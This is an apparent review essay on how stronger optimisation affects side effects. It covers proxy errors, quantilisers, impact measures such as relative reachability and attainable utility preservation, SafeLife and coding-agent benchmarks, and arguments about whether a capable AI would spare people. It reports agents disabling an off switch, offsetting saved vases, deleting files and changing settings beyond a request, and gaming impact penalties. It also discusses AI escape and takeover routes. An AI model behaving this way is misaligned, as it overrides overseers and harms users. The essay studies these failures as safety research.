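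For example, suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x greater than 1. One candidate in a thousand then has an error above 10, while fewer than one in 10²³ has a true value above 10. Nearly every candidate with a very high score therefore has a large error. Making the list a thousand times longer also makes the largest error about ten times larger, whereas it raised the highest normal draw only from 3.24 to 4.86.

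Keeping a system's behaviour close to normal does not necessarily prevent this. Developers who train language models with human feedback often penalise KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the original behaviour have a heavy tail, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy acts like the original almost all the time but very rarely does something with an enormous reward. They think training is more likely to produce some other policy, and point out that a bounded reward would rule these policies out.

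Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They used each to score 30,000 random text sequences, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but the favourable theorem also requires errors to be independent of true value, and they think real reward models violate that condition.

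Their counterexample shows how much the outcome depends on the proxy's errors being independent of true value. Suppose the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad candidates, and makes large, normally distributed errors only about mediocre ones. The errors average zero at every level of true value and have no heavy tails. But because they vary more than true value does, the highest scores go to mediocre candidates with large positive errors. As the score needed for selection rises, the average true value of the selected candidates tends to zero, which is the average for all candidates.

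### Goals that can be fully met

Much of the problem comes from objectives that always reward a higher score. A designer might instead ask for a plan that is good enough. Suppose the optimiser in the correlation model picks at random from the plans with a task score above 1. At r = 0.3, the average damage is 0.46 whether it searches a hundred plans or a million, as long as at least one scores above 1. Choosing the best of a million plans caused damage of 1.46.

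This result is more encouraging than the one from the room where any path of up to 12 steps was acceptable. The stronger robot broke more vases there because its extra path was worse than the paths both robots knew. In the correlation model, the extra candidates come from the same distribution as the rest, so a longer list has the same mix of gentle and destructive plans.

An optimiser may keep acting even when its goal has a natural end. *Superintelligence 12* summarises Bostrom's example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still raise the probability that there really are ten, and it always values that more than stopping. It might count them again, build better instruments, and eventually divert most available resources to checking.

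The example depends on there being no penalty for checking. Suppose the first count leaves a 1 per cent chance of error and each recount divides that chance by ten. The first recount adds 0.009 to the probability of success, the second adds 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If success is worth 1 to the agent and each recount subtracts 0.0001, it stops after two recounts. With no penalty, it never has a reason to stop, although the gains soon become tiny. The reading guide adds that short time horizons and goals that are easy to achieve should make building large amounts of infrastructure less attractive than working directly on the task.

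Readers of the guide disagreed about how easily a designer could write such limits into the goal. One suggested restricting the agent's computing time, energy and working area, and accepting a certainty of 89 to 95 per cent. Another proposed telling the agent to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world, and argued that an AI system unable to understand the second part could not be expected to understand the first. That may be right about understanding, but the designers would still have to make the system pursue the second part, which adds the rest of the world to its goal.

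Asking for a plan that is good enough, rather than the best one, also helps when people judge plans by inspecting them. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagined searching through possible futures for the one that looks best to human inspectors. Some futures, which he called siren worlds, look irresistible but hide terrible features. Even if nobody designed any future to deceive, an unrestricted search will find futures that look extremely good to inspectors, and those are unlikely to be the best ones to live in. A random choice among the futures people judge acceptable would seldom select one of these, because they are rare.

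A search restricted to a thousand random futures will probably include no siren world, but no very good world either. Armstrong suggested searching only futures that follow from realistic choices. For example, twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures. That is few enough that they are unlikely to include a siren world, and they are much more likely to include a good world than 33 million futures drawn at random.

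### Quantilisers

Another weakness of an agent that settles for good enough is that it may build a second agent that maximises the same objective, since this could be an excellent way to reach its threshold. Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, a design that may avoid this and is summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. If people would hardly ever hand a task over to a maximiser, the quantiliser will rarely do so either.

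Taylor proved a limit on the harm from costs that the objective leaves out:

$$E_{\text{quantiliser}}[\text{cost}] \ \le \ \frac{1}{q}\, E_{\text{base}}[\text{cost}]$$

A quantiliser that keeps only the top tenth of the distribution makes each action at most ten times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, the expected harm can therefore rise at most tenfold. Suppose a human trader's ordinary trades each do an average of £5 of uncounted harm to the market. A quantiliser that picks from the top 10 per cent of those trades does at most £50 of harm on average, and one that picks from the top 1 per cent does at most £500. According to MIRI, no other strategy that keeps to the same limit on expected harm achieves a better expected score.

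The same reasoning applies to an optimiser that takes the best of n random draws. An action can win only if it is among the draws, so the expected cost is at most n times that of the base distribution. Doubling n adds about one bit of optimisation and doubles this ceiling. Actual costs may be far below the ceiling, and may even fall as n grows, as they did when r was negative. But stronger search weakens the guarantee without more information about how costs and scores are related.

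Quantilisers give up performance for this guarantee. In the correlation model, picking from the top tenth of plans gives an average task score of 1.75, against 4.86 for the best of a million. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses the general idea of making agents optimise less strongly. The intuition is that exploiting a faulty reward takes more optimisation than doing what the designers wanted. But the paper expects a significant loss of performance, because limiting optimisation restricts all of an agent's planning, and it does not expect the method to be worthwhile. It is more positive about limiting how far ahead an agent learns to plan, which need not harm its performance over shorter periods.

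The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The apple is very likely to be safe, whereas hard optimisation might select only from the bad ones. It also raises the question of where such a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour is an obvious candidate, but there is no record of it for tasks nobody has done. MIRI adds that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Choosing from the top 10 per cent can make an action ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so six such choices in a row could make a harmful sequence up to a million times as likely.

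### What simple models cannot settle

The correlation model assumes that r stays the same however hard the optimiser searches, which may be false. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways selecting for a proxy can go wrong, and suggests that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. At the lowest level, an optimiser selects for errors that happen to raise the proxy, along with true value. Next, it changes the proxy without affecting what the proxy used to indicate. It may then reach extreme cases where the old relationship between the two no longer holds. Finally, other optimisers, or parts of the system itself, may start to manipulate the proxy. A value of r estimated from weak systems could therefore have the wrong sign for strong ones.

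The model also takes each plan's damage as a given number. *Extinction Risks from AI* explains why this limits what such models can test. It considers the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if pursued to the extreme by a system, would lead to human extinction. It takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but asks what a model must contain to be useful for evaluating the argument for it. Its analogy is a dispute about whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon is stationary cannot help settle that dispute, however accurate it is otherwise.

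The paper lists several such requirements for the argument about AI. The things people care about, such as being alive or happy, must arise from more basic parts of the environment, since the difficulty of specifying them is part of the argument. The paper gives a model with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" as an example of an uninformative one. The agent must be able to take apart almost anything. The environment must allow outcomes that represent extinction and give the agent at least one way round restrictions, such as acting through other people, copying itself, interfering with the mechanism that restricts it, or using effects its designers did not know about.

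A list of plans with normally distributed scores for task and damage meets none of these requirements. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot can trade away almost anything people value, but the valuable attributes are still taken as given. We can use either model to check whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, but not to find the value of r for a powerful real-world system.

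*Extinction Risks from AI* concludes that a model with all the missing features may be too complex for rigorous analysis. It adds that testing the hypothesis by experiment might require building increasingly powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the hypothesis were true.

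## How impact is measured, and what capability does to the measures

In the previous section's models, each plan's damage was a given number. In practice, researchers need a formula for damage to test whether capable systems favour low-impact solutions.

The simplest formula compares the world before and after the optimiser acts. Suppose a camera photographs a room before and after a robot crosses it, and impact is the number of pixels that change. A broken vase might change 800 pixels and a turning fan 5,000. A robot penalised for each changed pixel could reduce its penalty more by stopping the fan at its original angle than by sparing the vase. Counting the things an action affects is no better. Arbital's *Low impact* points out that twitching a thumb exerts a minute gravitational force on atoms across the galaxy, so every action affects everything and gets the same score.

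### Why unrequested change tends to be bad

Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average. To see why, suppose someone keeps ten books in the order she likes. A random reshuffle has about one chance in 3.6 million of producing that order again. Rohin Shah and colleagues instead inferred what people want from how they have arranged a place. As *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) summarises it, if a room contains intact vases, people must have gone out of their way to avoid them, so a robot should avoid them too.

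The argument applies to random changes in places that people have arranged, so it gives no reason to preserve a tumour. An optimiser's side effects aren't random, because it makes the changes that help with its task. Whether those changes are worse than random ones depends on how success at the task correlates with damage.

Measuring the size of an AI system's effects is also different from measuring their harm. Armstrong (2017), in *Low impact versus low side effects*, imagines that the surface of Venus warms by one degree while an AI system is looking for a cure for cancer. Most people would accept that in exchange for the cure, so a measure of harmful side effects should give the warming little weight. A measure of impact should give it enormous weight, because only an immensely powerful system could warm a planet, and the change would show that the attempt to limit the system had failed.

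Measures of impact and measures of side effects also need different baselines. A low-impact system can match its baseline by doing nothing. If the task is to cure cancer, the baseline for side effects might be a world without cancer and without any terrible consequences of the cure. The system may be unable to reach such a world, so it has to choose which departures from it to accept, and people may not like its choices. The claim that capable systems favour low-impact solutions is therefore separate from the claim that they favour solutions with few harmful side effects. A system that cured cancer and harmed nobody would be evidence against the first claim and for the second.

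### A world in which nobody switched the system on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the actual world with one in which the AI system never came on. They imagine that the start signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through. The system maximises

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where u is its score on the task, R is its impact and μ sets how much impact counts. They put an upper limit on u but not on R, so that no amount of task success can pay for unlimited impact.

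To calculate R, they describe each possible world by the values of millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values count as the same world, so the angle of a fan need not matter. In one version, R is the largest change in the probability of any such description V:

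$$R = \max_V \left| P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X) \right|$$

Using probabilities keeps chance effects out of the impact score. Suppose the system makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who then decides a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want this to count as high impact, since many small events could have swung the vote.

This version mainly detects systems that make one particular future likely. Suppose a million descriptions are equally likely without the system. If the system makes one of them certain, R is almost 1. If it makes a million other descriptions equally likely, R is only one in a million, although none of the original futures can now happen. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest a version that measures how much difference X makes to the expected value of many different utility functions, and another that measures how much evidence a later observer would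 need to tell whether the system had ever been on.

Choosing μ is hard. Designers could begin with a value so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system acts. But a million small reductions might have no effect and the next one might permit dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe value, because the news that the system had done something useful could itself change the world. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for ways to exempt the effect people want. In one, two systems each calculate one coordinate for a laser that must deflect an asteroid. Each works as though the other were off and the laser would miss, so its own answer seems to have no impact.

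### Reachability and attainable utility

Other researchers measure impact by what the agent can still do afterwards. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues give the agent its task reward minus β times the distance between the current state and a baseline state. The weight β should be high enough that a robot goes round a vase, but low enough that it still breaks eggs when someone orders an omelette.

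One possible distance is whether the agent can get back to the baseline. This "unreachability" measure gives the maximum penalty of 1 for anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which is the average loss of access to all possible states:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

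Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline and S is the set of all states. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. Some versions also reduce R(s; x) when getting from s to x takes many steps.

Two vases in a room, each either intact or broken, have four possible states between them. If both are intact, the robot can reach all four. After it breaks one it can reach two, and after it breaks both, only one. The penalty before multiplying by β is therefore 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking two. In general, the penalty for breaking n vases is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. It is 0.999 for ten vases and barely more for a hundred, so in this simple case the measure soon stops distinguishing large losses from very large ones.

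Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them. Turner and colleagues use this form:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \text{nothing}) \right|$$

R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in state s, and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still get under auxiliary goal i. If there are a hundred vases and a hundred goals, each worth 1 if a different vase stays intact, the penalty is 0.01λ for breaking one vase and 0.1λ for breaking ten. The penalty grows in proportion to the number of vases broken only because the designer chose goals that depend on the vases.

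Designers usually can't choose goals so precisely. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) relies on the observation that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals often preserves its ability to pursue the correct one, even though nobody has specified the correct goal. Theorems about keeping options open are relevant to when this observation holds.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, and this can affect whether people stay in control. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable an off switch. With a do-nothing baseline, agents disabled the switch when the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty counted all changes. However, penalising all changes may also lead an agent to avoid useful ones.

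### Three baselines on a conveyor belt

A good distance measure can still produce bad behaviour if the baseline is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues showed this on a small grid with a conveyor belt that moves one square after each of the agent's actions. In one test, the belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere. In the other, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off.

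| Baseline | What the agent did about the sushi | What it did about the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | took it off the belt | saved it |
| Doing nothing from the start | left it alone | usually saved it, then put it back |
| Doing nothing at the latest step | left it alone | saved it |

The agents in the table have relative reachability or attainable utility penalties. When the baseline is the starting state, the person's meal counts as an irreversible change, so the agent prevents it, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

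The do-nothing baseline avoids interference, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an agent that saves it is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore collects its 50 points and puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. One version of relative reachability avoided this by not penalising reversible changes, so there was no penalty to offset.

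The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalised only once for saving the vase. To catch delayed effects, such as putting a vase on a belt that will later destroy it, Krakovna and colleagues simulate what would follow if the agent took the action, or didn't, and then did nothing. The baseline is still imperfect, because a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing. A driving agent would therefore not be penalised for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* instead proposes rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible, excluding tasks that would have become impossible by default.

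An agent with no penalty did well in both conveyor tests, scoring 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, where 1 is the best possible score, so the bad behaviour in those tests came from the penalties. But in a third test, the shortest route involved pushing a box irretrievably into a corner. The agent with no penalty took that route and scored 0, while agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the longer, safe route with every baseline.

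### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, and small disturbances can spread far. An agent moves around the grid, adding and removing cells. Depending on the level, it earns three points for each cell it creates in a marked area or one point for each red cell it removes. It earns another point for reaching the exit. Fragile green patterns lie among the targets, but disturbing them doesn't change the reward. Some levels also contain "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random.

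To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run a copy of the level without the agent for the same number of steps. They then sample 1,000 further states from each version and calculate how often each square contains a green cell. The score is the minimum total movement of cells needed to turn one pattern of frequencies into the other, plus a penalty for cells that have appeared or disappeared. Destroying a pattern therefore raises the score much more than moving it slightly. An agent that disturbs no green cells on a static board scores zero.

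The agents learned using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and were tested ten times on each of 100 levels of each type. Some agents had no penalty, while others lost λ points for every cell that differed from its starting state. The next table gives results for static boards. Each measure has a maximum of 1.

| Task | Penalty λ | Task performance | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
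| Create patterns | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Create patterns | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Create patterns | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Remove patterns | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Remove patterns | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The unpenalised agents became competent within two million training steps. Their side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent early on, as they stopped wandering and concentrated on their targets. They then kept improving at the task, but their side effects stopped falling. The early fall and its cause fit the selection claim, since an agent that wanders breaks things for no benefit, but the later plateau does not fit it.

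Wainwright and Eckersley give two reasons for the remaining damage. The agents still made mistakes, which better search might remove. More importantly, damage often helped the agents. In levels where the agent only has to reach the exit, walking through a fragile green pattern is far easier than walking through a robust yellow one that would soon regrow. Wainwright and Eckersley say that the policy that earns the most reward sometimes avoids disruption, but that this is far from typical.

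The simple penalty failed on boards that changed by themselves. In removal levels with spawners, a penalty of 0.5 reduced damage to green patterns from 0.28 to 0.23 but raised disturbance of yellow ones from 0.09 to 0.91. The agents destroyed new growth to return the board to its starting state, which is the same failure as in the sushi problem, but on a larger board. At a penalty of 1.5, agents did almost nothing.

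Turner and colleagues then compared five kinds of agent on four SafeLife tasks. Two had no penalty, one using PPO and the other DQN, another standard algorithm. A third had roughly the penalty Wainwright and Eckersley used. The other two used AUP with a single auxiliary goal, which came from a network that compressed the screen into one number for one agent and from a random formula for the other. Neither goal contained any information about green patterns. The agents trained for five million steps, or six million on the crowded static boards, and were tested on the same levels. The table compares unpenalised PPO with the AUP agent that used the compression network.

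| Task | Reward of AUP | Side effects of AUP, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy static boards | higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns, easy static boards | about equal | about 75% |
| Create patterns, crowded static boards | lower | 63% |
| Create patterns, boards with spawners | 11% higher | 39% |

The agents with the simpler penalty did less damage than AUP on the easy removal task and the crowded boards. However, they earned less reward than AUP on all four tasks, and usually none on boards with spawners. AUP with the random formula cut side effects by 48 per cent on boards with spawners and made little difference elsewhere. DQN eventually earned more reward than AUP on the easy creation boards but did very badly on boards with spawners.

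On three of the four tasks, gentler policies earned at least as much reward as PPO's, which supports the availability claim. But PPO did not learn these policies when trained on the task reward alone. The need for a penalty is evidence against the selection claim in these levels.

The AUP results do not prove that stronger optimisers would behave the same way. Wherever AUP earned more reward, the PPO agents had clearly not found the best policy for their own objective, and a better search might have found a gentler policy or a more destructive one. Turner and colleagues think the penalty may have helped the agents learn. They also say that avoiding side effects might reduce an optimal agent's reward, even though it didn't always reduce reward in these experiments. The agents were small networks, and training time is only a stand-in for search strength.

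### Agents that use computers

Agents built on language models can delete files, send emails and change system settings, so researchers have started to measure side effects in ordinary computer work. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, start with a coding task that already has a test for success. A language model makes a small, innocent change to the request and writes a second test for a particular harm. The agent sees neither test. In one task, a user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another, but doesn't add them again if it runs twice. One agent met the request by emptying the source file, which the user hadn't asked it to change.

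Four leading agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed an average of 95 per cent of the 150 tasks, but only 37 per cent without causing the harm. These figures don't show how often agents do damage in normal use, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that an earlier, weaker agent had completed while causing the harm. This selection also prevents a fair comparison with the weaker agents, since even an equally weak new agent would probably do less harm on tasks chosen because another agent had caused harm on them. The results do show that an agent can be very good at a task and still complete it destructively.

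*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) classifies the wording that leads to such damage. About 23 per cent of the altered requests it classified asked for a clean or tidy result, and agents responded by deleting source files and backups as clutter. Another 8 per cent stressed success or convenience, and agents installed software or changed system-wide settings to ensure it, even when less intrusive options existed. The second pattern looks more like determined pursuit of the stated goal than weak search.

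Checks of this kind need a definition of damage too. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) has a language model read an agent's logs and flag changes beyond what the task required. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label each tool in advance by its effect:

- pure tools only calculate;
- read tools look at information without changing it;
- write tools make changes that someone can correct later;
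- destructive tools do things that nobody can take back, such as deleting an event, paying for an order or sending an email.

A program can replay an agent's actions and check whether the agent asked before each destructive one. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient has read it, although a measure based only on the mailbox would register one extra message.

Kovalenko and Redchych trained a small model on examples of both efficient and careful tool use. Its success rate rose from 53 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of task. The model was also efficient with tools it had never seen, but its cautious habit of asking first carried over only partly.

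Other work tests how models weigh damage against completing a task. *HarvestBench* (2026) tells a model that an animal is in its path and what the model would give up by avoiding it. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, so a single score for gentleness would hide a difference between kinds of harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents. It replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts the size of the penalty in response to observed failures.

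### What changes as the agent gets stronger

In the earlier room with two vases, both robots knew a harmless 12-step detour and a 10-step path through one vase, but only the stronger robot knew the 8-step path through both. Suppose each robot now minimises steps plus 5 times relative reachability. The detour scores 12 and the path through one vase scores 10 + 2.5 = 12.5, so the weaker robot takes the detour. The path through both vases scores 8 + 3.75 = 11.75, so the stronger robot breaks both. A flat penalty of 2.5 per vase would have kept both robots on the detour, but relative reachability adds only half as much for the second vase as for the first. If stronger search also found a 9-step path round both vases, however, the robot would take that path, which is three steps shorter than the detour.

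Capability can also change the measure itself. Relative reachability depends on what the agent can do. If a robot learns to rebuild a broken vase exactly, the version that ignores how long it takes to reach a state no longer penalises the breakage, even if the robot never repairs the vase. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure depends on what the system can predict. A weak system cannot predict how its actions will affect the Shanghai stock exchange, so its probabilities with and without X stay close together. A stronger one can predict more of its effects, so the same action may receive a larger penalty.

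Arbital describes how an impact measure could fail suddenly as a system becomes more capable. A weak system's model of the world may contain only a few causal links, so it can reduce its impact by choosing actions that affect fewer things. A stronger system may model every action as affecting everything. If the measure counts affected things, all actions then have the same maximum penalty, and the system behaves as though there were no penalty, even though it would have looked safe throughout its early tests.

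Better learning should help AUP in one respect. The agent has to estimate how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal, and a more capable learner could make those estimates more accurate, which would bring the computed penalty closer to the one AUP defines. When Turner and colleagues used more complicated auxiliary goals in SafeLife, which were harder to learn, the agents generally did more damage.

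An impact formula is only a proxy for what the designers meant, so an agent that searches more plans is more likely to find one that scores as low-impact but isn't. According to Arbital, a penalty is likely to push the agent towards such plans, because they let it complete the task without being penalised. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that using billions of variables will make the measure very difficult to game, because a plan would have to satisfy all of them at once. They also acknowledge that an extremely powerful system might gain enough control to set the variables to any values, so the penalty would have to stop it before it gained that control.

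Arbital also suggests using impact measures less ambitiously, to list a plan's effects by size so that people can question the large ones before the system acts. People would decide which effects were acceptable, so the measure would only have to list every large effect.

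## What an optimiser gains and loses by preserving its surroundings

Designers can add impact penalties to give an agent a reason to leave its surroundings alone. Some writers think a capable agent would have such reasons even without a penalty, and even if its only goal were to make paperclips. It might need its surroundings, learn from them, trade with the people in them, or want to use them later.

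An agent spares something if it gains more progress towards its goal by doing so than it loses. The loss includes whatever it could have made from the materials and space. If the agent doesn't value the thing for its own sake, the gain consists only of what the thing does for its goal. Greater capability can increase either the gain or the loss. An agent that learns to make medicine from a forest's plants has more reason to keep the forest, while one that learns to build factories on the land has more reason to clear it.

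### Things the agent depends on

Morari argues that b must be large for any agent powerful enough to reshape the world. The argument has four main steps:

1. To control something complex, an agent needs an accurate internal model of it. A system that runs a chemical plant has to represent the chemistry.
2. An accurate model of the world includes the agent itself and whatever it relies on.
3. An agent with such a model will work out that destroying what it relies on would defeat its own goal, so it will protect those things.
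4. The agent can never stop relying on its environment, because some processes in any real environment are computationally irreducible.

Morari presents preserving one's environment as an extension of instrumental convergence. If nearly every agent has a reason to preserve itself, and no agent can survive without its environment, then nearly every agent also has a reason to preserve its environment.

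The third step protects only what the agent cannot replace. An AI system in a data centre today needs people to run power stations, make chips and repair cables, and it would soon stop working if they all died. If it later had robots that could do this work, it would no longer need the people, and an accurate model of the world would reflect that. It would not need topsoil or bees either, since it needed them only because people have to eat. A more capable agent can replace more things, so this protection tends to weaken as capability grows.

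Morari considers a similar objection about a ruthless chief executive who understands other people well and uses them only for personal gain. He replies that the executive's power comes from the organisation, and that staff leave, partners defect and regulators step in, as he thinks happened at Enron, WeWork and Theranos. But those companies failed because other people could withdraw their help or impose penalties. An AI system whose workers were robots or copies of itself would have no staff who could leave.

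In the fourth step, Morari addresses an agent that replaces everything around it. He argues that an agent cannot separate out irreducible processes, such as weather and evolution, because they are too entangled with the rest of the world. An agent that takes over such a process still has to wait for the outcome, so he concludes that it remains dependent.

But an agent does not necessarily need a process just because it cannot predict it. People drain marshes although they cannot forecast every movement of the water, and once the marsh is gone they no longer need to forecast it. Replacing a meadow with a car park makes that piece of land easier to predict. Irreducibility may mean that an agent always faces something it cannot forecast, but this could be turbulence in its cooling systems rather than anything alive. Morari himself says that the claim about entanglement needs more formal work.

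Uncertainty about its surroundings gives an agent a modest reason to preserve them. If it needs a harvest and doesn't know which insects the crop relies on, it should protect more insects than it can prove it needs. This reason weakens as the agent learns which insects matter, and disappears if the agent stops needing crops.

### What human history shows

Morari also offers human history as suggestive evidence. As people became more knowledgeable and powerful, they extended moral concern from their tribe to their nation, to all humans, and then to other species and ecosystems. They have also not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

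States have held back from using nuclear weapons partly because they fear retaliation, which supports the idea that capable agents avoid damage when they would suffer for it. Fear of retaliation doesn't fully explain why they have also held back against countries without nuclear weapons, so moral norms or concern for reputation may have played a part. An agent that nobody could punish, and that had no such norms or concerns, would lack these reasons for restraint.

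The growth of moral concern is hard to attribute to intelligence. Morari acknowledges that it also coincided with material abundance and particular cultural traditions, and that the twentieth century combined unprecedented knowledge with the worst atrocities. He sees the atrocities as failures to act on knowledge, which he counts as a lack of intelligence, but he recognises that this explanation could make his theory impossible to disprove. People who come to care about whales have also changed their goals, so their restraint doesn't show that better search with the same goal does less damage.

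Human capability has also driven species to extinction. In the 1870s, American hunters learned by telegraph where passenger pigeons were nesting, travelled there by rail and shipped the birds to cities. Better communication and transport helped the hunters find and destroy the pigeons. The species had numbered in the billions, and the last known bird died in a zoo in 1914. The hunters' customers did not depend on the pigeons because they could eat other meat.

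Morari agrees that people are causing a sixth mass extinction, and concludes that humans are not intelligent enough to manage a planet. But less intelligent animals have not caused anything similar, because they lack the ability. This fits a pattern in which damage rises with capability, at least up to the human level. Morari predicts that damage would fall again in a system much more intelligent than humans, but history contains no example of such a system.

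### Information that is hard to recreate

An agent might spare a forest because it could use information the forest contains. Suppose the agent can gain 10 by clearing the forest now, or study the forest for a year and then gain 9 by clearing it. If the agent thinks the study has a 5 per cent chance of revealing something worth a further 50 to its goal, waiting has an expected value of 9 + 0.05 × 50, or 11.5, so it waits.

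The value of the information delays the clearing by a year, after which the agent clears the forest unless using what it has learned requires living trees. A stronger agent might learn as much in a week or from a single hectare. If the process it wanted to study was irreducible, it would have to let that process run, but it could do so in a small reserve, and only while it still had a use for the results.

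An optimiser can also preserve information about a thing without preserving the thing itself. A librarian who has photographed every page of a book can burn the book without losing the text. In the discussion below Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI calls it plausible that an AI system would save the states of people's brains and sell them to aliens. The aliens might then bring those people back to life, but the AI system would not need to keep their original bodies or the Earth.

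### Trade with people

People might offer an AI system goods and services in return for being left alone. Supporters of this idea often appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, illustrates this with two imaginary countries.

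| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia then works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Trade saves both countries time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

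The calculation assumes that Sylvania keeps its land and its workers. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If using Sylvania's land itself would save Freedonia ten hours, and seizing the land took fewer than nine hours of work, Freedonia would do better to seize it. Comparative advantage shows that trading with another country is better than leaving it alone, but not that trading is better than conquest. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, whose work was not always worth the price of their hay once there were cars.

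Soares also argues that people keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the same atoms into something more useful, and he expects the number of cows to fall sharply if laboratories learn to grow meat. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI system would likewise stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. Many horses are still alive, but he attributes this to people who enjoy having them around.

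Trade could protect people for longer if they had something an AI system could neither take nor make. One reader of Soares's essay thought several AI systems could agree to divide everything among themselves and leave people out of the negotiations. Another replied that AI systems could trade with people too, especially if people had AI tools of their own.

### Care for later steps in a plan

An agent may also spare things because it will need them later. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a person whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. She has no cocoa, so she has to go to the shop. On the way, she mustn't break the eggs or ruin the oven, because she still needs them, although she won't care if the oven melts once the cake is ready. Getting cocoa is a subgoal, which she pursues only because it helps with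 the cake, and it carries an unstated condition that she should not make her other subgoals much harder.

A chef who bakes cakes to keep a restaurant in business has to be more careful. She doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so she avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that could be useful. She also puts the eggs where the other chefs can find them, because their work contributes to the same goal. Wentworth and Lorell observe that she might still be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city.

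Wentworth and Lorell then suggest a way to protect the taxi driver. Many plans in a restaurant require clean plates, counter space and money. If a chef keeps these available to everybody, she will rarely obstruct the other people there, whatever they are trying to do. Wentworth and Lorell propose building an AI system that has no final goal and respects such conditions throughout the world. They hope it would also be predictable and easy for people to correct. The idea resembles attainable utility preservation, which also tries to keep many goals achievable.

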